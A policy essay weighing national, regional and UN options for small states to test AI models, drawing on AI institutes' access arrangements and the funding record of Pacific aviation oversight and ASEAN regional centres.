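The argument for national bodies starts with governments' power to act. If a patient helpline gives out wrong doses, the health ministry has to switch it off. Only a government can order a bank to fix a security flaw or ask parliament for a new law. A regional official can advise on these decisions but cannot make them, and may need several governments' consent before advising publicly.

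Ng Chee Khern makes a similar point about Southeast Asian cooperation in general in *What ASEAN can and cannot do for Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026). ASEAN's founders deliberately made it loose, which has helped it last but also makes it less effective. Singapore therefore needs to know where its own responsibility begins.

A national unit could be small. Three specialists at £100,000 each would cost 20 pence a head in a country of 1.5 million people, but £3 a head in Tonga. They could receive incident reports, check suppliers' contracts and read test results from abroad. They would not have to write their own testing software, because they could use Inspect, the British institute's open-source evaluation framework. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes already use it. The specialists could also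 examine police or hospital records that their government would not send to a shared office.

Supporters of regional bodies can reply that a national unit of three people cannot cover every subject. Fifteen such units would employ 45 specialists and cost £4.5 million a year, and many of them would test the same chatbots. Employing one specialist in each country and a shared team of ten would cost £2.5 million a year.

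A shared regional team would be of little use without a specialist in each country to work with it. The EU's AI Office already has this problem with European governments that have not named a contact point, and a regional team elsewhere would have it with any ministry where nobody reads its warnings. A state that can afford only one specialist should therefore probably employ that person at home and share other specialists through the regional team. The national post and the regional team conflict only if ministers treat a contribution to the regional budget as a reason not to fill the post.

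### A partnership with a leading institute

If fifteen governments have no evaluators, a committee they form will also lack the expertise to test AI models. A partnership with the United Kingdom or Singapore would put a small state in touch with people who already test frontier models, and would need the agreement of only two governments.

Leading institutes have signed several bilateral agreements. In April 2024, the American and British institutes agreed to work together, and Britain also has partnerships with Canada and France, according to CSIS. Britain and Singapore signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI safety in November 2024. The most recent agreement is between Britain and Australia. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists the agreement's aims as sharing information on new capabilities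 and good testing practice, doing joint research and supporting the international network.

Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed its agreement with Britain, so Britain does not insist on a fully staffed partner. But Australia has about 27 million people and strong universities, and Singapore already had an institute when it signed, so both could offer useful work in return. Their agreements are weak evidence of what Britain would do for Barbados, which could offer much less.

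Britain seems willing to help newcomers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British assistance. The institute's staff time is a tighter limit than Britain's willingness. The Forum of Small States has more than 100 members, and if a partnership with each took a tenth of one person's time, the work would occupy at least ten staff, or up to a tenth of the institute's technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching those staff even for work inside Britain.

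The strongest argument for a regional body is that one agreement with a Caribbean body would take far less of the institute's time than 15 agreements with separate ministries, and all 15 would see the results. The American institute set a precedent in 2024 when it opened a dialogue with the EU's AI Office on developing evaluation tools together. A regional body could also sign with several institutes, so a quarrel with one government would not end all the help.

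Some small states would still want bilateral agreements. Britain may tell Singapore things that it would not tell all eleven members of ASEAN, and Singapore would be foolish to give that up. Singapore could keep that information confidential and still share its test methods with Laos.

### Pooling at the UN or in the international network

If a frontier model is the same in every country, it is cheapest to test it once for the whole world, and a regional laboratory that repeated the test would waste money. CSIS argued similarly in 2024 that members of the international network of AI safety institutes could divide up research instead of duplicating it.

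*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, favours a system centred on the United Nations. It argues that individual countries and regions struggle to constrain AI through their own rules, yet none can escape its effects.

Singapore took this view to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that countries must "explore all options", including a framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, as the UN's climate convention did, and usually leaves the details to later agreements. Balakrishnan also suggested an international body to set common technical standards. According to Garekar, he gave the International Telecommunication Union and the International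 Atomic Energy Agency as models.

He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and a meaningful stake for states without advanced models. He called the convention an idea to explore, which is more tentative than the Singaporean "proposal" described in headlines. But that week Singapore joined more than 20 other signatories in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models.

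The UN had already held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations came from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, which each have fewer than 10 million people. They saw growing agreement that countries need the capacity to govern AI as well as access to it, and that no government, company or institution can govern it alone (conclusions reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

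*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. For a small state, these priorities are nearly the same, because it cannot do safety work without capacity.

Money is harder to find. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund and a network of centres to develop countries' skills. The Secretary-General later sent the General Assembly a report on voluntary ways to finance such work (noted by Zeng and colleagues). In Geneva the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking for commitments "backed by financing" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026)). A small state should not plan its testing around a UN fund before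 it knows how much the fund will pay and when.

Supporters of regional bodies reply partly that global agreements take too long. The next session of the Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has not yet authorised any sessions after that. The climate convention took about three years from the start of negotiations to entry into force, and governments then spent decades arguing over the details. An AI convention would also need the United States, whose government prefers bilateral partnerships to inclusive multilateral decisions, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

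A UN body would also have its own priorities. It might test whether a model helps people make pathogens, but it would be unlikely to check a patient helpline in Tetum. A state of 300,000 people has little influence among 193 members unless its neighbours support the same position.

Small states can work through both regional bodies and the UN. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told an ASEAN–UN summit in November that ASEAN should strengthen its partnership with the UN, according to AsiaOne's *For ASEAN, answer is to strengthen multilateralism and reinforce work of UN* (2026). The co-chairs of the Geneva meeting have also spoken of involving regions more deeply before the New York session (Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

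Suppose the British institute finds that a new model is unusually good at writing messages to defraud bank customers. The international network could agree on a test for this, and a regional team could translate the test into Lao and check whether the model's safeguards still work in that language. An official in Vientiane would then warn the banks. Laos could not easily do the work of the network or the regional team itself, but its own official could warn the banks with more authority than anyone else.

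### Who can test models before release

The hardest objection to a regional body is that it could have good staff but no unreleased AI models to test. Testing before release lets evaluators ask the developer to fix a dangerous flaw before anyone gets hurt, but developers have given very few governments this access.

The American institute has the most agreements. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on testing before release. A presidential order the next month asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the institute's evaluators would benefit from the order.

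Britain's institute also depends on developers' goodwill. Anthropic says it has given early access to the Japanese institute as well as the American and British ones. The EU's AI Office has an unusual advantage because it can require information and access by law.

Australia has received a weaker promise. The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic in April provides for technical exchanges with Australia's institute, but it has no legal effect and does not mention access before release. Anthropic says it will also share findings about its models and take part in joint evaluations. This would be valuable to a new institute, though Anthropic could stop at any time.

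Even Britain's access proved fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's reason as "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of interruption and conclude that the institute can no longer take its access for granted.

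If the US government can interrupt access for a close ally with a well-funded institute, a new office in Kuala Lumpur or Bridgetown can't expect more reliable access. A developer may also see every extra tester as another possible leak, and an office that answers to 15 governments has more people to vet.

### What a regional team could test anyway

The objection is decisive against a regional body that small states create mainly to screen frontier models before release, but much weaker against one that checks the products they already use. A ministry buys a chatbot after its release, so the body can test it through the same paid service as any other customer.

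Large institutes test released models too. The British and American institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, after its release in July 2026 but before the planned publication of its weights. They found it performed well below the latest leading models on cybersecurity (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

Open-weight models give evaluators more freedom. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. A regional team could keep a copy and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, which it cannot do with an online service that the company keeps changing. It could remove the safeguards to see what a criminal might get from the model, and it could test a health product with real patient records without sending them to a company abroad.

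UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two leading open models from 2026 with earlier closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks and simulated attacks on company networks, the open models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

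A small state could easily pay for the computing. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs, the number the institute generally averaged, would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek. Building the simulated network would be much harder because it took experts to design, so a regional team would do better to borrow one from a large institute.

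The gap also gives small states some warning. If the London institute reports that a closed model has become much better at breaking into networks, a small state can assume that criminals may be able to download something similar, without the safeguards, within months. A regional team could spend that time helping banks and power companies fix their systems. But the estimate comes from only two open models, and the institute tested only cybersecurity. It does not claim that other open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

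Paid access to a model can be cut off. On 12 June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, covering every location outside the United States and all foreigners inside it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, but an evaluator in the middle of testing it would have lost more than two weeks. A regional team therefore has good reason to test at least one open-weight model that its members could fall back on.

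### Whether a large market can buy access

A region with a large combined market, such as the EU, should find it easier to get safer contract terms or answers about a product on sale there.

A large market helps less with access to unreleased models, as the EU discovered in June. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but American export controls ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House. The size of the EU's market may have helped persuade the company, but it did not stop Washington. The AI Act would probably not have helped either, because it mainly covers models that developers offer in the EU. The much smaller Caribbean Community would have far less influence over Anthropic or Washington.

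Besides customers, a country can offer AI companies energy and sites for data centres. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic also covers energy supply and data centres, and Anthropic wants to expand there. Malaysia, which has attracted many data centres, might have similar influence. It could ask for technical exchanges that include evaluators from the rest of ASEAN, but it might prefer to keep the benefit for itself.

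The United States may also grant access country by country. At the G7 summit in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested privileged access to the latest models for "trusted partners", CEPA reports. Singapore might qualify where Laos would not. In that case Singapore would do better to negotiate bilaterally, and insisting on equal access for all eleven ASEAN members could leave them all without access.

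Test results may be easier to obtain than models. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) urges Washington to review leading models through the institutes' international network. If it did, a region with a seat in the network could ask for the findings its members need, such as whether a model can attack common banking software, without handling the model. The Caribbean and the Pacific would first have to win a seat, and a regional body would have a stronger claim to one than any single island.

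### Pressure to choose between blocs

China and the United States are building rival groups. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation and develop their own capabilities. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants noted that WAICO had no Western signatories and few African ones, and thought it offered few clear commitments.

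The American-led group, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration and had 24 signatories by summer 2026, including small states such as Costa Rica and Panama. Many of them want assurance that they will keep access to American models. Neither group is a testing institute, but a small state may worry that if it joins one, it will lose technology or money from the other.

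ASEAN had no common position on either Pax Silica or WAICO in September 2026, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Singapore, which had signed the Pax Silica declaration, was considering an invitation to WAICO on its own. The EU did join Pax Silica as a bloc, although Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also joined separately.

Critics of regional bodies can fairly ask how governments that cannot agree on these groups would run a safety office together. An American developer might refuse to share secrets with an office that employs officials from WAICO's members, and a Chinese partner might not want to fund one that follows American testing standards. If the members split between the blocs, either side could block work that embarrassed its supplier.

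A regional team that holds no secrets would avoid much of this trouble. It could put the same questions to American and Chinese models in its members' languages and publish the answers. There is demand for such comparisons, since Tanner and colleagues report that some firms now use Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable, or combine the two. A ministry in Vientiane has little reason to trust Washington's opinion of a Chinese chatbot or Beijing's opinion of an American one. It might trust its neighbours' results more if no outside government paid for most of the work.

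## How much pooling saves: the evidence from aviation safety

Supporters and critics of regional bodies disagree first about cost. Supporters think AI safety work is expensive to set up and similar enough in neighbouring states that one team can serve them all. Critics think the states' needs differ too much, or that coordination will use up the savings. No regional AI body has operated long enough to settle this, but small states have shared aviation inspectors for more than 20 years, and a simple calculation shows what to look for in their experience.

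### A simple model of the savings

Suppose n neighbouring states want to test AI products. A testing team needs F specialists, however many states it serves. Each state needs v local staff for jobs such as receiving incident reports. If the states share a team, each also needs c liaison staff to send it requests and pass its results to ministries. The states need n(F + v) staff in total if each has its own team, and F + n(v + c) if they share one.

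The following numbers are invented. Eight separate national units, each with a fixed staff of 12 and two local staff, need 8 × 14 = 112 posts. A shared team needs one fixed staff of 12, plus two local staff and one liaison officer per state, or 12 + 8 × 3 = 36 posts. Sharing saves 76 posts, or £7.6 million a year at the £100,000 per specialist assumed earlier.

Coordination would cancel this saving only if each state needed more than ten liaison officers. Differences between the states matter more, because some of the specialists' work will be useful in only one country. If that were true of half the work, each state would need six specialists of its own, and the total would rise to 78 posts, still well below the 112 needed for separate units. With these numbers, sharing saves posts as long as at least about a tenth of the specialists' work is common to all eight states.

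A few similar neighbours get most of the benefit of pooling. Eight states need 4.5 posts each, and expanding the group to 16 would reduce that only to 3.75.

However, eight small states would never hire 112 people. They might each have two officials, who would deal with complaints and read what the large institutes publish. That would make 16 posts in total, with no testing capacity.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Posts | Cost a year | Testing teams |
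|---|---|---|---|
| Eight full national units | 112 | £11.2 million | Eight |
| One shared team | 36 | £3.6 million | One |
| Two officials in each state | 16 | £1.6 million | None |

A finance minister would compare the shared team with the 16 existing officials and see £2 million of new spending, or £250,000 per state. Pooling is by far the cheapest way to get a testing team, but that only matters if the states want one enough to pay for it. Coordination also looks more expensive in this comparison, because eight of the 20 extra posts are for liaison officers, who do no testing. If the existing officials could do the liaison work, the extra cost would fall to £150,000 per state.

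### How states share aviation inspectors

Aviation has a similar fixed cost. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for supervising airlines, airports and air traffic control, and audits how well each state applies them. According to the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), its quality manager, George Tudreu, told a symposium in July 2025 that small Pacific states have few flights but the same obligations to ICAO as larger states.

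Some states meet these obligations through a regional safety oversight organisation, which gives several countries access to the same inspectors and advisers. In most cases each government remains legally responsible and makes the final decisions. According to ICAO's *Regional Safety Cooperation*, states usually share because they are short of money, technical resources or qualified people.

ICAO distinguishes three levels of service. Level 1 bodies advise, level 2 bodies also help with operational work such as inspections, and level 3 bodies can issue certificates. Governments have been much more willing to share experts than to give up the power to decide. ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* (2025) lists 15 organisations and the levels they report. Only the European Union's aviation agency and a committee of Russia and eight other former Soviet republics report all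 three.

The Caribbean's Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight System (CASSOS) grew out of an arrangement that began in 2001. Its members, which include Barbados, Jamaica, Haiti and several of the small eastern islands, fund it themselves. It works at level 1 in nine fields, from pilots' licences to accident investigation. CASSOS is at least evidence that Caribbean states will maintain a shared advisory body for two decades.

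Central America's agency, ACSA, has operated since 2000 and reports working at level 2. It serves six countries, including Belize, which has fewer than 500,000 people. ACSA belongs to the region's air navigation corporation and gets part of its money from the corporation's operating income, according to ICAO, so it depends less on payments from six finance ministries. An AI office would have no parent organization with such income.

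### Nine inspectors for ten Pacific states

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) is the best documented of these bodies. Ten states founded it by treaty, and all of them except Papua New Guinea have fewer than 1.5 million people. It has operated from Port Vila, Vanuatu, since 2007. Australia, Fiji and New Zealand are non-voting associate members.

Each member agrees a yearly work plan with PASO. PASO's inspectors check airlines, airports and air traffic services against the rules and recommend what to do. The national authority decides whether to act. According to the World Bank's *Pacific Islands* (2018), PASO had seven staff and a pool of nine inspectors, with up to ten others it could call on. The nine covered aircraft maintenance, flight operations, airports, air traffic and security.

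Qualified aviation inspectors are hard to find. PASO requires inspectors of large aircraft to have flown at least 5,000 hours in command, and inspectors of aircraft maintenance to have at least ten years' experience. Airlines pay people with these qualifications better than regulators do.

For each of the ten states to have its own inspector in each of the five fields, they would have needed 50 inspectors. In 2017 PASO provided 426 days of oversight, about what two people can do in a year at 220 working days each, so 50 inspectors would have been idle most of the time. This is the strongest evidence that pooling saves specialists, because a small state may need someone in all five fields but for only a few days a year in each. The same goes for AI, where Samoa might need an expert in network intrusion for two weeks a year and an expert in biological risks for one week.

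The Cook Islands, with about 17,000 people, is an example of what a member gets. In 2021 the country was about to reopen its border with New Zealand, and many safety certificates were due for renewal. In March, PASO sent a flight inspector to oversee the renewals of the three pilots who examine the country's other pilots. Five inspectors followed in May and spent eight days reviewing the airline, the two main airports and air traffic services, according to PASO's *Annual Report 2021*.

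Dennis Hoskin, head of the national aviation authority, still had to sign the certificates. "The buck stops with me as Director," he said. PASO's airport inspector also trained a local colleague, Makea Pauka, during the audit at Rarotonga. Pauka then inspected the airport at Aitutaki with only remote supervision.

The members could have hired inspectors from a larger country's authority instead, much as a small state might attach itself to Britain's AI institute. The Asian Development Bank considered this alternative in a review of its own project, *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)*, and concluded that PASO had a significant advantage because members get dedicated advice and administrative support. PASO also borrows specialists from the Australian, Fijian, New Zealand and Papua New Guinean authorities when its own pool is short.

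### Unpaid fees and donors' money

PASO saved its members from hiring dozens of inspectors, but it has struggled to pay the few it employs. It started with a loan from the Asian Development Bank, guaranteed by Kiribati, Papua New Guinea, Samoa and Vanuatu. Members paid a subscription and bought services as they needed them, but they did not buy enough days of service to cover the salaries of PASO's full-time experts and its other fixed costs.

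PASO also had difficulty collecting its fees. In several states the law requires airlines, airports or pilots to pay for their own inspections, and when they did not pay, PASO could not claim the money from the government. Members also approved PASO's annual budgets but did not always pay what they already owed. ADB warned in 2011 that the organisation could eventually fail without secure funding, and described its early management as weak. PASO made losses through 2013, when it was close to insolvency and its members asked the World Bank for help.

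The World Bank responded with a grant of about $2.15 million and a reform programme. PASO's deficit shrank to AUD 0.2 million in 2014 and disappeared in 2016, and PASO had a surplus of AUD 0.11 million in 2017. In 2018 the World Bank prepared another $3.55 million because the first grant had not covered training new inspectors or a working IT system.

In February 2018 the members agreed to replace fees for each service with fixed contributions, based on how much inspection each state needed. PASO expected to spend about AUD 2.55 million a year from 2020 to 2022. The members would pay 70% of this, an average of AUD 178,000 each, and donors, associate members and Vanuatu would cover the rest. Five members already charged departing international passengers AUD 5 for safety and security. At that rate, about 356,000 passengers a year would have covered the members' share.

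When the pandemic stopped most flights, Australia provided AUD 2 million so that members could get free inspections. In 2021 PASO spent AUD 4.7 million, far more than planned, and ended the year with a surplus of about AUD 12,000. Only one member paid late. But PASO still listed a lasting funding model as unfinished work. New Zealand had just promised NZ$9.1 million over five years, and Australia provided another AUD 1.1 million for 2025.

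This record weakens the argument that small states will willingly pay for a shared team because it is cheaper than separate ones. The hypothetical AI team would cost each state £250,000 a year more than it spends now. Under PASO's plan, members would have paid less than £100,000 each on average for a service that international law requires them to have, yet PASO still needed donors.

The plan to charge by the day would also be a risky model for an AI body. The body's permanent staff cost the same whether members ask for ten tests or none, so members should pay for them with fixed contributions. A daily fee is better suited to extra work, such as testing a product that only one ministry uses.

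### Whether the members became safer

Members have used PASO more over time. Oversight days grew from 272 in 2014 to 519 in 2019, according to the World Bank and Scoop's *Positive Outlook Forecast For Pacific Aviation Safety And Security Services*. They fell to 239 in 2020, reached 683 in 2021 with Australian funding, and were at 568 in 2024. PASO also completed more of what it planned, going from about half of the members' recommended work in 2015 to 80% in 2017.

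None of this proves that flying became safer. A good test would compare each member's ICAO audit scores before and after it joined, but the World Bank's 2018 evaluation measured PASO's recruitment, its pool of inspectors and the use of its services. In 2017, the World Bank had also narrowed the project's aim from ensuring effective oversight in the region to strengthening PASO's capacity to coordinate that oversight.

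The project's final rating was "satisfactory", though the World Bank's *Pacific Islands* (2023) rated its monitoring and evaluation only "modest". PASO (2022) reported that participants at the closing workshop called the project an outstanding success. The reform appears to have rescued PASO and improved how it was run, but the effect on safety is much less certain.

In 2018, 11 years after PASO began work, the World Bank described its members' audit results as less than satisfactory. ICAO's standards had expanded in the meantime, so a state could improve and still fall short. The Pacific was evidently still behind in March 2025, when ICAO's regional director, Tao Ma, welcomed a new strategy that he hoped would move the region "towards parity with the rest of the world".

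Even a full set of scores would be hard to interpret. Over the same years, a $220 million World Bank programme improved airports and regulation in five of the ten members, so better results there might be due more to the programme than to PASO. Comparing members with non-members would not solve the problem. States join because they are too small to keep their own inspectors, and such states would probably score worse than Fiji or New Zealand with or without PASO. ICAO has surveyed governments about the performance and effectiveness of regional bodies, which suggests it does not think the question is settled.

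The audits also exposed a problem that more shared inspectors would not fix. After an audit, a state is supposed to answer ICAO's findings and show what it has corrected. The World Bank found that PASO's members rarely did, mainly because their own authorities had no experts in the relevant subjects. In 2021 Australia offered to pay for surveillance, meaning checks between the main audits, but few members accepted. PASO blamed the pandemic and national systems that were not ready for the work.

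In the model, these are the two local posts in each state. PASO's experience suggests filling them first, even if the shared team then starts with six people instead of 12.

### How far AI testing resembles aviation

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, called for aviation-style safeguards for AI in September 2026, according to CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026).

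Sharing should work better for AI than for aircraft. PASO's members share inspectors but hardly ever results, because an inspection of Rarotonga's runway gives Tonga no information about its own. With AI, neighbours can share many test results as well as testers, so each state should save more, unless a large institute has already done the same test.

Distance also matters less in AI evaluation than in aviation inspection. When the pandemic closed borders, PASO's inspectors guided national staff through audits by video and completed 54 certifications remotely in 2021. But Hoskin was uneasy about going two years without a close inspection, and inspectors can't physically examine a runway for cracks by video. AI evaluators can do most of their testing online from the start.

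The comparison with aviation is weaker because AI safety lacks settled standards. An aviation inspector uses a checklist based on rules that nearly every country accepts. AI evaluators have had joint guidance from the institutes' network only since July 2026, and it does not set a required level of safety for a patient helpline. A regional AI team would have to work out its own pass marks, and eight health ministries might each want different ones.

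Agreement was also slow in the Pacific, despite global rules. PASO's members endorsed a common framework of procedures and inspection tools, based on New Zealand's rules, only in November 2025. The Cook Islands, Nauru and Vanuatu were then testing it. Ten states needed 18 years to get that far, even with ICAO's standards to build on, so an AI body should start with something small, such as one shared test for helplines.

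Aviation authorities also face pressure that AI officials do not. ICAO publishes its audit results, the European Union can ban a country's airlines, and the United States can stop them from adding routes. A tourist island that fails badly could lose much of its income. No one publishes comparable results for AI supervision, and no chatbot company will stop serving Tonga because it has no evaluators. Unless something goes wrong, ministers can put off paying for an AI team for years without any visible penalty.

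ICAO also checks the regional bodies themselves. It ran a trial audit of PASO in 2019 and marked it unsatisfactory on 139 questions. ICAO's *RSOO/RAIO Assessment Programme* now provides a standard way to evaluate such organisations. Until the institutes' network offers something similar for AI, Singapore's or Britain's institute could repeat a few of a regional team's tests each year and publish any results that differ.

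The pace of change is harder to weigh. The Cook Islands renew their pilot examiners' ratings every two years and recertify their airline every five, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months. If this faster pace doubled the fixed staff in the example from 12 to 24, separate units would need 208 posts and a shared team 48, so sharing would save 160 posts instead of 76. But the shared team would cost each state £400,000 a year more than its two officials do, instead of £250,000, which would make it more tempting to do nothing.

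The states could limit costs by testing fewer products. A team of 12 could retest the five chatbots that ministries use most whenever a new version came out, and leave the rest to the large institutes or to the companies' own reports. Ministers would have to choose the five together.

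## Who pays, who hosts and who staffs a regional body: the record in Southeast Asia and Africa

A regional body needs a funded team before ministers can choose which chatbots it should test. Regional organisations often take years to open the bodies they announce. The chair's statement from ASEAN's May summit (ASEAN, 2026) mentions at least seven centres or hubs still in preparation, on subjects from haze and climate change to the creative industries and AI for small businesses. Critics of regional AI bodies expect governments to sign a declaration and then wait for someone else to pay, while supporters expect governments to fund and staff the bodies they have promised.

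### Why each state would rather its neighbours paid

The team of 12 specialists in the earlier example costs £1.2 million a year and serves eight states. If each state values the team's work at £250,000 a year, the total benefit is £2 million, so the team is worth having. Splitting the cost equally means each state pays £150,000 and is £100,000 better off.

If one state stops paying, the team shrinks by an eighth. If the team's usefulness shrinks in proportion, that state saves £150,000 and loses about £31,000 of benefit. Every state has the same incentive to free-ride, and if they all do, there is no team.

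The result changes if one state has much more at stake than the others. Each pound spent on the team brings an ordinary member 21 pence of benefit, so none of them would pay for it alone. But a state with a large banking sector might value the team at £1.5 million, or £1.25 for every pound spent, and would fund the whole team even if its seven neighbours gave nothing. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument about NATO in 1966 to explain why the largest members of an alliance tend to carry more than their share of the cost. Small states benefit from such an arrangement, though they have little say in what the large state buys.

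A regional body can refuse some services to members that don't pay, such as a place on a course or a test in the national language. Published warnings are harder to withhold, and doing so would be unwise, because a fraud that succeeds in Cambodia may reach Thai bank customers next. Organisations can also punish non-payers directly, as the African Union did in 2020 when it suspended South Sudan from its meetings over unpaid contributions. But that penalty shuts out a country that badly needs the help.

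### Four ways to split the bill

ASEAN's charter requires all members to contribute equally to its secretariat. If the eleven members split the cost of a $2.2 million AI team equally, Indonesia and Timor-Leste would each pay $200,000. Equal shares are simple and give every member the same claim to direct the work. They also keep budgets small, because the team can cost no more than eleven times what the poorest member will agree to pay.

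If members paid in proportion to the size of their economies, Indonesia would owe roughly $750,000 and Timor-Leste about $1,000. The African Union uses a similar scale, under which five of the largest economies pay nearly half of the members' contributions. Such a scale is fairer to poor countries, but the large payers will want more control, and the budget suffers if one of them falls behind on its payments. A minimum payment of perhaps $10,000 would give the smallest members a stronger claim to be heard.

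When the host state pays most of a regional body's costs, the members avoid months of argument over how to split them. The host usually gets something in return, such as jobs, prestige and more influence over the body's work. But the body then depends on one government's budget, and the other members may never get into the habit of paying.

Outside donors can give a new regional body more money than its small members could raise, often at the start, when it needs money most. They tend to prefer funding buildings and projects to paying salaries. When they leave, the members may have no other funding ready.

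Agreeing on a formula also does not guarantee that members will pay on time. Members of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office approved its budgets and then paid late. ASEAN (2016) attached a schedule of members' contributions to its treaty for an animal health centre, which settles who owes what before the centre opens, but a finance ministry can fall behind on a treaty obligation too. A host that pays for everything does not have to collect contributions from other members, which may be the most practical advantage of that arrangement.

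### Four ASEAN centres

ASEAN has tried most of these arrangements in disaster relief, public health and cybersecurity.

| Centre | Announced | Working | Seat | Budget and funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster centre (AHA Centre) | July 2005 | November 2011 | Jakarta | Equal payments from members; Japan and other partners fund much of the programme work |
| Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence | September 2018 | October 2019 | Singapore | S$30 million over five years from Singapore |
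| Public health centre (ACPHEED) | November 2020 | Still in preparation in September 2026 | Bangkok, with functions in Indonesia and Vietnam | $50 million pledged by Japan and $15 million by Australia |
| Regional computer emergency response team | October 2022 | Launched October 2024; members still bringing it into operation in May 2026 | Singapore | Up to $10.1 million over ten years from Singapore |

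The AHA Centre coordinates help after earthquakes, floods and storms. ASEAN governments provided for it in a disaster treaty signed seven months after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. They ran an interim version from 2007 and signed the agreement to establish the permanent centre in 2011. It monitors hazards, keeps emergency supplies in warehouses and sends out assessment teams, whose members work for national agencies between disasters.

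Singapore opened the cybersecurity centre about a year after announcing it. The centre trains officials from across ASEAN, so Singapore could hire instructors and invite participants without waiting for the other governments to agree on anything difficult. Countries such as Japan can support individual courses. Japan also backs a similar training centre in Bangkok, and ASEAN's leaders praised both centres in May 2026.

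The regional response team has the same host and secure funding, but its work depends more on other countries because it is meant to pass warnings about cyberattacks between national response teams. Singapore's contribution of about $1 million a year, or 17 cents per resident, pays for the facility but doesn't oblige agencies in other countries to report embarrassing break-ins. In May 2026, 19 months after the launch, the leaders welcomed "progress in operationalising" the team and its system for sharing information. Some of it may well be working by now, but that is a long time for a team whose host and budget were settled from the start.

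An AI incident register would have the same difficulty. Malaysia could write a reporting form and pay for the database, but the register would contain only Malaysian incidents until other governments reported theirs.

### The contest for the public health centre

ASEAN's leaders announced the ASEAN Centre for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases (ACPHEED) in November 2020, eight months into the pandemic. Japan had paid for a feasibility study by the consultancy McKinsey. Japan would commit a further $50 million once ASEAN had chosen a host, according to The ASEAN Magazine's *ASEAN Center for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases (ACPHEED)*. This was a sensible condition for a donor, but it made hosting the centre more valuable and gave the candidates another reason not to give way.

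Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam all wanted to host ASEAN's health emergency centre. In May 2022 the Thai health minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said six of the ten members at the time supported Thailand (Bangkok Post's *Thais vie to open Asean health emergency hub*). ASEAN decides by consensus rather than majority vote, so Indonesia and Vietnam did not have to give way.

The talks lasted almost two years, according to a Thai account by Thaiprayoon, Winothai and colleagues (2024), *Establishment of the ACPHEED in the Three Host Countries*. They credit the deal to the three governments moving from defending their bids to discussing what each wanted from the centre, which made it possible to give all three a part of it. Thailand got the secretariat and the work on responding to outbreaks, Indonesia got detection and Vietnam got prevention, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs'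 *Thailand advocates for the conclusion of the Establishment Agreement* (2025).

Melinda Martinus suggested in Fulcrum's *Can a Regional Public Health Emergency Centre Work for ASEAN?* that three host governments could move faster than ten governments that all wanted to discuss minor technicalities. The three can also share the burden. The drawback of dividing the work is that detection, prevention and response depend on each other. Staff in Indonesia may spot an outbreak that colleagues in Bangkok then have to deal with. Each office also needs premises, managers and an understanding with its host government.

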